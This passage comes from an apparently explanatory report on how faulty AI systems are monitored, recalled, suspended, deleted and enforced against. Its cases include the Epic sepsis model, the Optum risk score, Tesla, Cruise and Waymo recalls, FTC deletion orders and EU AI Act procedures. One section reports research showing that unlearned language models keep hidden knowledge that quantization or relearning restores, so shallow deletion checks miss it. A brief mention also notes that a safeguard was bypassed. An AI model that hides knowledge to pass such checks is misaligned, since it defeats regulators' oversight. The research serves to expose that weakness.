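Hospitals face a similar gap in detecting errors. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so it recorded no error when both the warning system and the doctors missed a case.

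### Predictions that change the outcome

If a system warns of sepsis and a doctor prevents it with early treatment, the records show a warning without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct alerts was off by about 65% and the observed share of cases caught was off by about 40%, although the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a system that was saving lives.

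Their correction estimates what would have happened without the model:

corrected share of correct alerts = P(D|A) − CE/P(A)

P(D|A) is the observed share of alerts followed by the bad outcome, P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, and CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of the outcome. Suppose a system raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Of those 100, 30 become seriously ill, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents serious illness in another 20. Based on the observed outcomes, 30% of the alerts appear correct. CE is −0.02 because the alerts prevented 20 cases among 1,000 patients, so the corrected share is 0.30 + 0.02/0.10, or 50%.

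The correction tracked the true values closely in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate depends on the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both who gets treated and who gets ill. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient. Hiding the system's output for randomly chosen patients would allow a more direct comparison, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes ethically difficult once the system is part of normal care.

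A system's predictions can also make it look better than it is. If investigators search flagged claims more thoroughly, they will find more irregularities in them, and the flags will seem well founded. Wong and colleagues worried that an alert might similarly prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model came into use, so a large distortion seems unlikely.

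### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A University of Michigan study published in 2021 compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

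Epic's sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 in the University of Michigan's evaluation, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in official quality measures and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Epic's calculation was not wrong, but it mostly showed that the model could recognise cases doctors already knew about.

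Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it uses an international consensus definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own data. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems between 2023 and 2025:

| Measure | First version | Second version |
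|---|---|---|
| AUC, by health system | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site, and an audit found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by different sepsis rates. But staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct warning of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

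The gap between Epic's figures and outside results extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers five of the company's prediction models, including ones for hospital readmission and missed appointments, and concludes that they performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own.

### A health-risk score that measured the wrong thing

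A vendor can also check for bias and miss it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, including the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health.

The software predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it seemed fair by that measure. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic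 selection for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final decisions for most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

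The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. In a joint test with the researchers, a new version of the algorithm that predicted a mix of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum and the researchers planned to build the improvement into a later release. Optum said it appreciated the work but considered the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. New York's financial and health regulators announced an investigation, as reported in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

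Researchers rarely get such complete access. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US government, found 11 studies that linked 13 healthcare algorithms to continuing or worsening disparities. The reviewers also examined six other algorithms in depth and found the least published information on those built by software vendors.

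### Which harms monitoring finds early, late or never

Monitoring finds sudden, common faults early if the inputs visibly change or the outcomes are known quickly. It can detect a broken data feed or a new payroll format within days, and a clear rise in wrong flags across a large office within two or three months.

Monitoring is slow to detect small increases in error, especially in small groups. One office may need years to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, while a supplier with data from 50 offices could do it in weeks. Slow investigations and appeals add further delay in both cases.

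Monitoring never detects some harms, however long it lasts. These include wrongful refusals whose outcomes nobody observes, unequal treatment of groups that the records do not identify, and consequences outside the provider's data, such as an eviction after a payment is stopped. A system can also pass every check against its target when that target is the wrong one, as the health-risk score did by accurately predicting costs.

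## Fixing, suspending, recalling and deleting systems

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to act on a faulty high-risk system before an authority orders them to. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw, disable or recall it. Deployers have a separate duty to stop using a system that may be dangerous. Both duties take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other high-risk duties.

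### Duties that need no order

Withdrawing a system stops further sales, while recalling it means getting deployers to return it or stop using it. American regulators use "recall" more loosely, and a US vehicle recall is often a software update that the car downloads.

The provider chooses among these steps "as appropriate", so the supplier of the benefits software could decide that a patch is enough. It must tell its distributors and, where applicable, the offices that use the software. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the supplier must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, but it does not have to tell affected people.

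The duty to correct applies only if there is a breach of the Act, so a supplier that considers a tenfold gap in wrong flags an acceptable residual risk may conclude that it has nothing to correct.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend use of a system when they have reason to suspect a risk. EU product law limits the relevant risks to dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose, so a few ordinary errors would not be enough. A volunteer's letter about 22 cleaners probably would be enough, at least once the office had checked its own files. The provision makes no exception for systems that people depend on. It also sets no test for switching a system back on, so an office could resume use three days later because the supplier had promised to look into the problem.

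*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in only seven. None fully explained when operation may resume. Perez also used two language models to classify reports of AI harm. By their classifications, nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents, a rough figure because known incidents are not a random sample. For physical harms, what was missing was mostly the technical means to stop the system, while for economic and societal harms it was mostly legal or institutional. A benefits office, for example, can easily switch off its software, but someone there needs the authority to do it.

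### What each correction repairs

| Correction | What it can repair in the benefits office | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A specific fault, such as treating late wage reports as hidden income | Faults that nobody has found yet |
| Changed threshold | Too many flags overall | Unequal treatment of groups, and more undetected fraud |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that an update introduced | Older faults, and drift in the outside world |
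| Retraining | Outdated or biased patterns, if the new data are better | Any bias in the new data |
| Narrower permitted use | Errors on claims the software handles badly, such as old ones with missing documents | Errors on all other claims, and staff who ignore the limit |
| Shutdown | All new flags | The need to process claims some other way |

Changing the threshold can greatly reduce the total number of wrong flags without making the system fairer. Suppose the supplier raises the score needed for a flag, and the rate of wrong flags falls from 2% to 1% for people with one employer and from 20% to 10% for people with several. In the first office, wrong flags drop from 380 to 190 a year, but people with several employers are still ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with one.

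Retraining can reproduce the old bias if the office has investigated only the claims that the faulty software flagged. A correction can also count as a substantial modification and so require a new conformity assessment.

Fixing, suspending, recalling or deleting a system does not change past decisions. After a patch, the supplier could run the old and new versions on last year's claims. If the old version flags 900 claims and the new one flags only 650 of those, the office can reopen the other 250 first. Article 20 does not clearly require this comparison, since it concerns the system's compliance and not the decisions people made with it.

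Copies of data, such as a list of suspected fraudsters, can also stay wrong after the original is corrected. EU data-protection law requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This helps only if the organisation kept track of the recipients.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Road vehicles provide the best public evidence on whether software fixes work. US manufacturers must file recall reports, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, can investigate whether a fix was adequate.

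On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla's update enlarged the warnings on some models and checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain situations. It also locked drivers out of Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored the road.

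NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had reached 90% of the cars by the first quarterly report and 99% by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a trip to a workshop seldom reach as large a share.

It is much less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 25 April 2024, after 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost control on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the automatic steering, which switched it off but left cruise control running.

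Tesla had included an optional setting to address accidental overrides, which switches off both functions together so that the car slows noticeably. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains that on cars already sold, drivers had to find this setting in a menu and turn it on, and could turn it off even while driving. NHTSA also tested the attention warnings with the cabin camera covered and could not find any difference in when they began before and after the update.

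Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the fix failed, because the crash rate might still have fallen. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. The optional setting and the test results are better reasons to doubt the fix. The risk has not clearly ended. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported further deaths in cars where Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system was reportedly engaged, though this does not establish that either system caused the crashes.

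Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a different Tesla inquiry, into about 100 crashes in which cars hit obstacles while their owners moved them by remote control. No one was injured, and Tesla had improved how the cars detect obstacles, moving gates and blocked cameras. It is easier to test whether a car detects a gate than whether a larger warning will keep a bored driver attentive for the next five years.

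### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a crash.

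The California State Assembly notes that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The suspension removed the danger at once. A patch could not have done so, because the authorities no longer trusted what Cruise told them. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, owns its cars and can restrict or update all of them very quickly. Its faults have come back anyway. The first half of the freeway story comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, covers the later recall:

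| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. |
| 16 June | Waymo began installing new software, eventually on all 3,871 affected vehicles. |
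| 25 June | Freeway driving began to resume. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Another three. |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. |
| End of November | Waymo had recalled all 4,488 vehicles, with no final fix. |

California called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment were present in the construction zones, although Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the October and November incidents. The state's order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This narrowed the permitted use without shutting the service down. Freeway trips had been available in only five of the company's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations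 of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. They would stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents that month and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

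In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The number of incidents also depends on how far the cars drove and how closely schools were watching, so this does not show that the update made the cars worse. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Still, the repeat incidents suggest that the fix was incomplete, and the narrow restriction that the district asked for would have protected children while engineers checked whether it worked.

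Waymo used such a restriction for floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, the company restricted its whole fleet of 3,791 vehicles at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction reduced the danger within hours, but the software still had the fault, so a car could still drive into a flood that Waymo had failed to predict. NHTSA therefore told Waymo that the company had not supplied a final remedy and had to amend its report.

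These cases suggest that a company should first restrict use, then repair the system, and lift the restriction only after evidence from real use shows that the repair works, perhaps in one city at a time. In June 2026, Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the new software. That is very little time to learn how the cars handle construction zones, which vary from week to week.

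### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6%), in 182 recall events. About 43% of the events came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was wrong diagnoses or measurements, followed by delays or loss of function.

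In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a similar share of a somewhat older group of devices had been recalled. Companies had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, 113 times in total, mainly because of software problems. The two studies largely cover the same devices, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

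The 6% recall rate may understate how many of these devices are faulty, because many were new and their faults had had little time to come to light. The figures may also miss failures that go unnoticed, such as a device missing tumours in a small hospital. In both studies, recalled devices averaged about three recalls each, which suggests that the first correction often did not fix the problem, though separate recalls can also concern different faults or versions.

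Lee and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without reported clinical validation. Without a clinical study, some faults that it could have found appear only when hospitals start using the device, which fits the high number of early recalls. But the link may have other causes. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events, perhaps because far more hospitals use their products.

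An FDA recall can mean correcting a device on site and keeping it in use. If a hospital patches software that misread scans, doctors still have to find the patients whose scans it misread. Delayed diagnosis will already have harmed some of them.

### Orders to delete models

In a few cases, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies delete models because of how the companies obtained or used the underlying data. Lawyers often call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to hand over unlawful profits.

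The FTC first ordered such a deletion in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but the Everalbum case drew attention to the remedy. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had applied face recognition to many users' photos without their consent, used some of the photos to develop its technology, and kept photos from closed accounts. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the facial data it had taken without consent, and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

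In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order and paid $1.5 million over a diet app that collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023, Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, agreed to delete models and other products derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed.

The December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to the problem of high-risk systems. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, it had not properly tested the system's accuracy, and false matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. One photo produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition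 for security for five years. The company also had to delete the photos and any models derived from them, and tell other companies that had received the material to do the same.

The FTC has since changed direction. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review earlier orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The Rytr order had not involved deletion, and the agency's main objection was to condemning a tool merely because people might misuse it. That objection does not apply to a company that trains a model on unlawfully collected photos. Even so, neither companies nor affected people can safely assume that the FTC will order deletion as readily as it did in 2023.

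### Does deletion help the people harmed?

Deletion works best when the unlawful collection of data is itself the harm. An Everalbum user who never agreed to face recognition gets much of what she would want if the company destroys her facial data and the model it built with her photos. The threat of deletion can also deter other companies, because a fine can be cheaper than obtaining consent from a million people, but deletion could mean losing the product.

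The loss is often smaller than it sounds, though. Everalbum had already closed the Ever app and become a face-recognition company called Paravision. After the settlement, Paravision said that its latest model, released in September 2020, did not use any Ever users' data. The company therefore had to delete models that it had at least partly replaced. It paid no fine and kept what its engineers had learned from building the deleted models. Outsiders also have trouble confirming a deletion, so the FTC relies heavily on sworn statements.

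Deletion prevents the girl whom Rite Aid's staff searched from being matched with the same photo again, but it does not remedy the first search. The ban on using the technology probably protects shoppers more, since without it Rite Aid could have bought a new system that made the same mistakes. Deletion can also be combined with refunds, as in Ring's case, where the FTC later sent Ring's customers more than $5.6 million.

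Deleting a system can destroy evidence needed by the people the deletion should help. If the supplier of the benefits software deletes the old version, nobody can run it again to find out which claims it wrongly flagged, and a cleaner who sues loses important evidence. An authority that orders deletion should first have the supplier identify everyone affected. It should also have an independent body keep a sealed copy until the deadline for lawsuits has passed.

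### What machine unlearning can remove

Deleting a whole model is expensive and may harm customers who did nothing wrong. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of selected training data while keeping the rest of what the model learned. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without those data, which is feasible for a small fraud-scoring model but can be extremely expensive for a large language model.

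*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a way to reduce the retraining needed to delete data. The provider splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one person's record requires retraining only one model. The advantage shrinks quickly if many people request deletion. After 100 deletions spread at random, the chance that a given part is untouched is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the provider has to retrain nearly everything. The provider must also have built the system this way from the start.

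Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. They are much cheaper but often hide information without removing it. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested language models after unlearning. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run.

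In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave models some of the removed facts and tested them on others. The models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. A regulator that checks a deletion only by asking the model a few questions could easily miss that the information is still there.

Even perfect unlearning would do little to help the cleaners. Removing one cleaner's record from the training data barely changes the software, because its bias comes from ten years of decisions about whom to investigate. Removing every cleaner's record could make things worse, since the software would then assess cleaners using patterns from other people's records. Unlearning is a remedy for people who do not want a company to use their data, but the cleaners need better data about people like them and a new review of their files.

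### When stopping does harm

People may depend on a faulty system, so switching it off can hurt them too. Suppose a repair to the benefits software will take eight weeks. In the first office, with 10,000 honest claims a year, the choices look roughly like this:

| What the office does for eight weeks | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Leaves the software on | 58 honest claimants each lose three weeks' payments |
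| Switches it off and reads every claim before paying | 1,538 honest claimants each wait an extra week |
| Switches it off, pays at once and checks later | No extra wait for honest claimants, but the office pays about 62 fraudulent claims that the software would have flagged |

Honest claimants lose almost nine times as many weeks of payment under the second choice as under the first. An office that considered only these two could reasonably argue for leaving the software on, although more than half of the wrong flags would fall on the tenth of claimants who have several employers. The third choice is better for all honest claimants, though it costs the office some money, part of which it can recover. Before accepting that a system is too important to stop, an authority should ask whether the organisation can manage without the harmful consequence, which here is the automatic stop to payments.

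It is harder to find an alternative to a suspended system when people cannot safely wait. If ambulance software ranks emergency calls badly, dispatchers must take over within minutes, which they can do only if they still practise ranking calls themselves. A hospital that switches off a faulty sepsis warning system also loses its correct warnings. These organisations need a tested manual procedure before they start using the system.

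Driverless cars raise a further difficulty, because suspending them and leaving them running can endanger different people. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports, so a passenger who switches to an ordinary taxi may be less safe. But that figure is an average over all driving, and the danger in a closed lane falls on road workers, who don't benefit from the ride. Restricting freeway trips while city service continues balances the interests of both groups better than a full shutdown or no restriction.

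A provider can limit a stop in this way only if it has built the system to allow it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the known way around its safeguards. The supplier of the benefits software could prepare for a limited stop by letting each office switch off scoring for one type of claim. People with several employers could then be protected the same afternoon, without stopping the software for everyone else.

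## Investigations, orders and fines by public authorities

If the supplier of the benefits software does not correct it voluntarily, a market surveillance authority can investigate and order the supplier to do so. National authorities have had these powers since 2 August 2026, but most of the duties they enforce start only in December 2027, so no breach of the high-risk duties has yet gone through the whole procedure. To illustrate how it should work, suppose the supplier first released the software in early 2028, so that the exemption for older systems does not apply, and has sold it to benefits offices in several member states.

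### From a complaint to an order

On 5 March 2029, an advice centre complains to the authorities in the supplier's home country that the software flags cleaners. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, financial supervisors normally handle AI that banks use in financial services, and medical-device authorities handle AI in those devices. For police, migration and court systems, member states must choose a data-protection authority or a body with the same guarantees of independence. No special rule covers benefits systems, so the complaint goes to whichever body the country has chosen for the remaining systems.

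The Act sets no deadline for acting on a complaint. But the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a serious-incident report, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's copy of the enforcement rules. In either case, the European Commission's *Article 79* requires an evaluation once the authority has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk.

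The supplier must give the authority full access to its documentation and its training and testing data, through a remote connection if appropriate. The inspectors can then see that ten years of past investigations concentrated on people with several small employers. They can ask both the supplier and the benefits office for logs, since each may hold some. General product law also allows an authority to acquire a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it, and the AI Act allows the authority to do this remotely. For example, inspectors could pose as an employer and send a hiring tool pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

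The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the supplier's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This limit protects trade secrets and hardly hinders the authority in a case like this one, because the bias comes from what the software learned from old cases and the programmers' instructions would probably not reveal it. Inspectors would learn more by running the software on 1,000 honest claims from each group.

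The evaluation has no time limit, which is a serious weakness. Suppose it takes six months. On 3 September, after hearing the supplier's side, the authority concludes that the supplier never properly examined its training data for bias, which the Act requires it to do. The authority orders the supplier to bring the software into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The supplier has at most 15 working days, so it must act by 24 September. It cannot retrain, test and reassess the software in three weeks, but it can disable the score, which is what the cleaners need most urgently.

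### When other countries object

Suppose the supplier only adds a warning to the manual. The authority then takes provisional measures on 1 October, banning further sales and ordering a recall in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives the Commission six months from the notification to settle a dispute.

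| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2029 | The advice centre complains |
| 3 September 2029 | The authority orders corrective action |
| 24 September 2029 | The supplier's deadline expires |
| 1 October 2029 | The authority bans and recalls the software at home, and notifies the others |
| 1 January 2030 | If nobody has objected, the measure counts as justified |
| 1 April 2030 | If another country or the Commission has objected, the Commission must decide by now |

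If the Commission considers a member state's ban on an AI system justified, every other member state must restrict the system too. If not, the ban must be lifted. This review is useful because a national authority might misjudge a system or use safety as a pretext to keep out a foreign competitor.

But the wait can harm honest claimants. If 20 offices abroad use the software and each wrongly flags 380 honest claims a year, as the first office does, together they wrongly flag 1,900 in three months and 3,800 in six. The order of 3 September obliges the supplier to correct its software throughout the EU, but a supplier that ignores the order at home is unlikely to obey it abroad. Other authorities can open their own cases sooner, though a second authority may prefer to wait for the Commission.

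The procedure also suits faulty systems better than faulty use. An authority that notifies the others must state the cause of the breach. The copy of Article 79 at ai-act-law.eu lists four causes: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the technical requirements, a shortcoming in the standards, and a breach of the transparency rules. None covers an office that ignores the supplier's instructions, so a warning about such an office might not reach other countries this way.

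### Misclassified systems, and compliant ones that are still dangerous

A provider can avoid these duties for a time by claiming that its system is exempt. *Article 80*, reproduced online by RGPD, lets an authority check such a claim if it has sufficient reason to doubt it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it sets a deadline for compliance. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements.

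Intent is hard to prove without evidence such as a revealing internal email. A company that called its scores for job applicants a "suggested reading order" could say it misunderstood the exemption. If the authority accepts this and the company complies on time, the company may pay nothing, even though it saved the cost of compliance for years.

Authorities can search the EU database for doubtful exemptions, which is a good reason to keep the registration requirement that the Commission wanted to abolish. But Article 80 covers only providers that relied on the exemption in Article 6(3). If a provider decided that its system was not covered by Annex III at all, the authority has to learn of the system some other way and use the general procedure in Article 79.

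A system can also meet every requirement and still do harm. Under *Article 82* of the RGPD, the authority must consult the national body that protects the rights concerned, and can then require measures to remove the risk. It can also act to protect other public interests. It could therefore challenge the tenfold gap in wrong flags even if the benefits supplier had followed every standard, though again it would have no legal figure to rely on.

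Article 83 deals with formal faults, such as a missing CE mark, declaration of conformity or registration. The authority does not have to show that the system is dangerous, so these cases should be much quicker. If the provider does not correct the fault, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled.

### Which systems belong to the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model or by another company in the same corporate group. The amended Article 75, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes several kinds of system from this category, including those for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The second is systems that are, or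 are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Provider and system | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises a separate deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up's hiring tool, built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| A model developer's hiring tool, built on its own model | AI Office | National authority |
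| A very large platform's built-in tool for ranking job applicants | AI Office | National authority |
| A bank's credit score, built on the bank's own model | Normally the national financial supervisor | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| A medical device that uses its maker's own model | National device authority | National device authority |

National authorities supervise the hypothetical benefits software because its supplier did not build it on a general-purpose model. They would also supervise it if the supplier had rented a model from another company. Two hiring tools that rank the same applicants equally badly can therefore have different supervisors.

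The AI Office already supervises general-purpose models, so it is reasonable for it to investigate a large developer once rather than have 27 national authorities do so separately. But when something goes wrong with a model developer's hiring tool, the AI Office can investigate the developer while a national authority investigates the employer, and each may have only part of the evidence.

A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate, setting out the facts and its reasons. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act, and applicants may miss out on jobs every week during that time. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system in that country, and it needs the authority's help if an investigation involves a public body's data or AI system.

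### How the AI Office conducts a case

The AI Office can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or require it by formal decision. A misleading answer can lead to a fine in either case. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary.

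The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system and to preserve relevant data and documents. The power to order preservation partly addresses a criticism by Perez, who found that no law on stopping AI systems fully specifies what evidence must be kept when a system is stopped. If issued in time, such an order would prevent a developer from deleting the faulty version of a hiring tool before anyone had worked out which applicants it had wrongly rejected.

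Before it finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the file on terms that protect business secrets, but not internal documents or correspondence between authorities. In its final decision, the AI Office can order the company to comply within a set period and impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase that fine. The AI Office must publish its decisions with the companies' names.

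A case can also end in binding commitments. A developer might offer to stop ranking applicants automatically, test its tool every month for differences between groups, and give the AI Office the results. If the AI Office accepts, it makes these commitments binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks a commitment or gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the facts change materially. Breaking a commitment can also lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

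Commitments can bring improvement faster than a fine that the company contests for years. But the AI Office may close the case without deciding whether the company broke the law, and rejected applicants then lose an official finding that might have helped them in court. Article 75b also gives them no right to comment on the commitments. It would be better to require the AI Office to consult affected people, and to accept commitments only if the company also identifies those it has already harmed.

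The AI Office's powers to find and punish a breach expire after five years. For a continuing or repeated breach, the period starts on the day the breach ends. Suppose a developer's hiring tool breaches the data requirements from January 2028 until June 2033. The AI Office can act until June 2038. If the period had started on the first day of the breach, it would have expired in January 2033, while the breach was still going on. This rule helps when harm takes years to notice. But the period starts when the breach ends, even if the harm continues. An applicant rejected in 2032 may still be earning less as a result in 2040, when the AI Office can no longer act.

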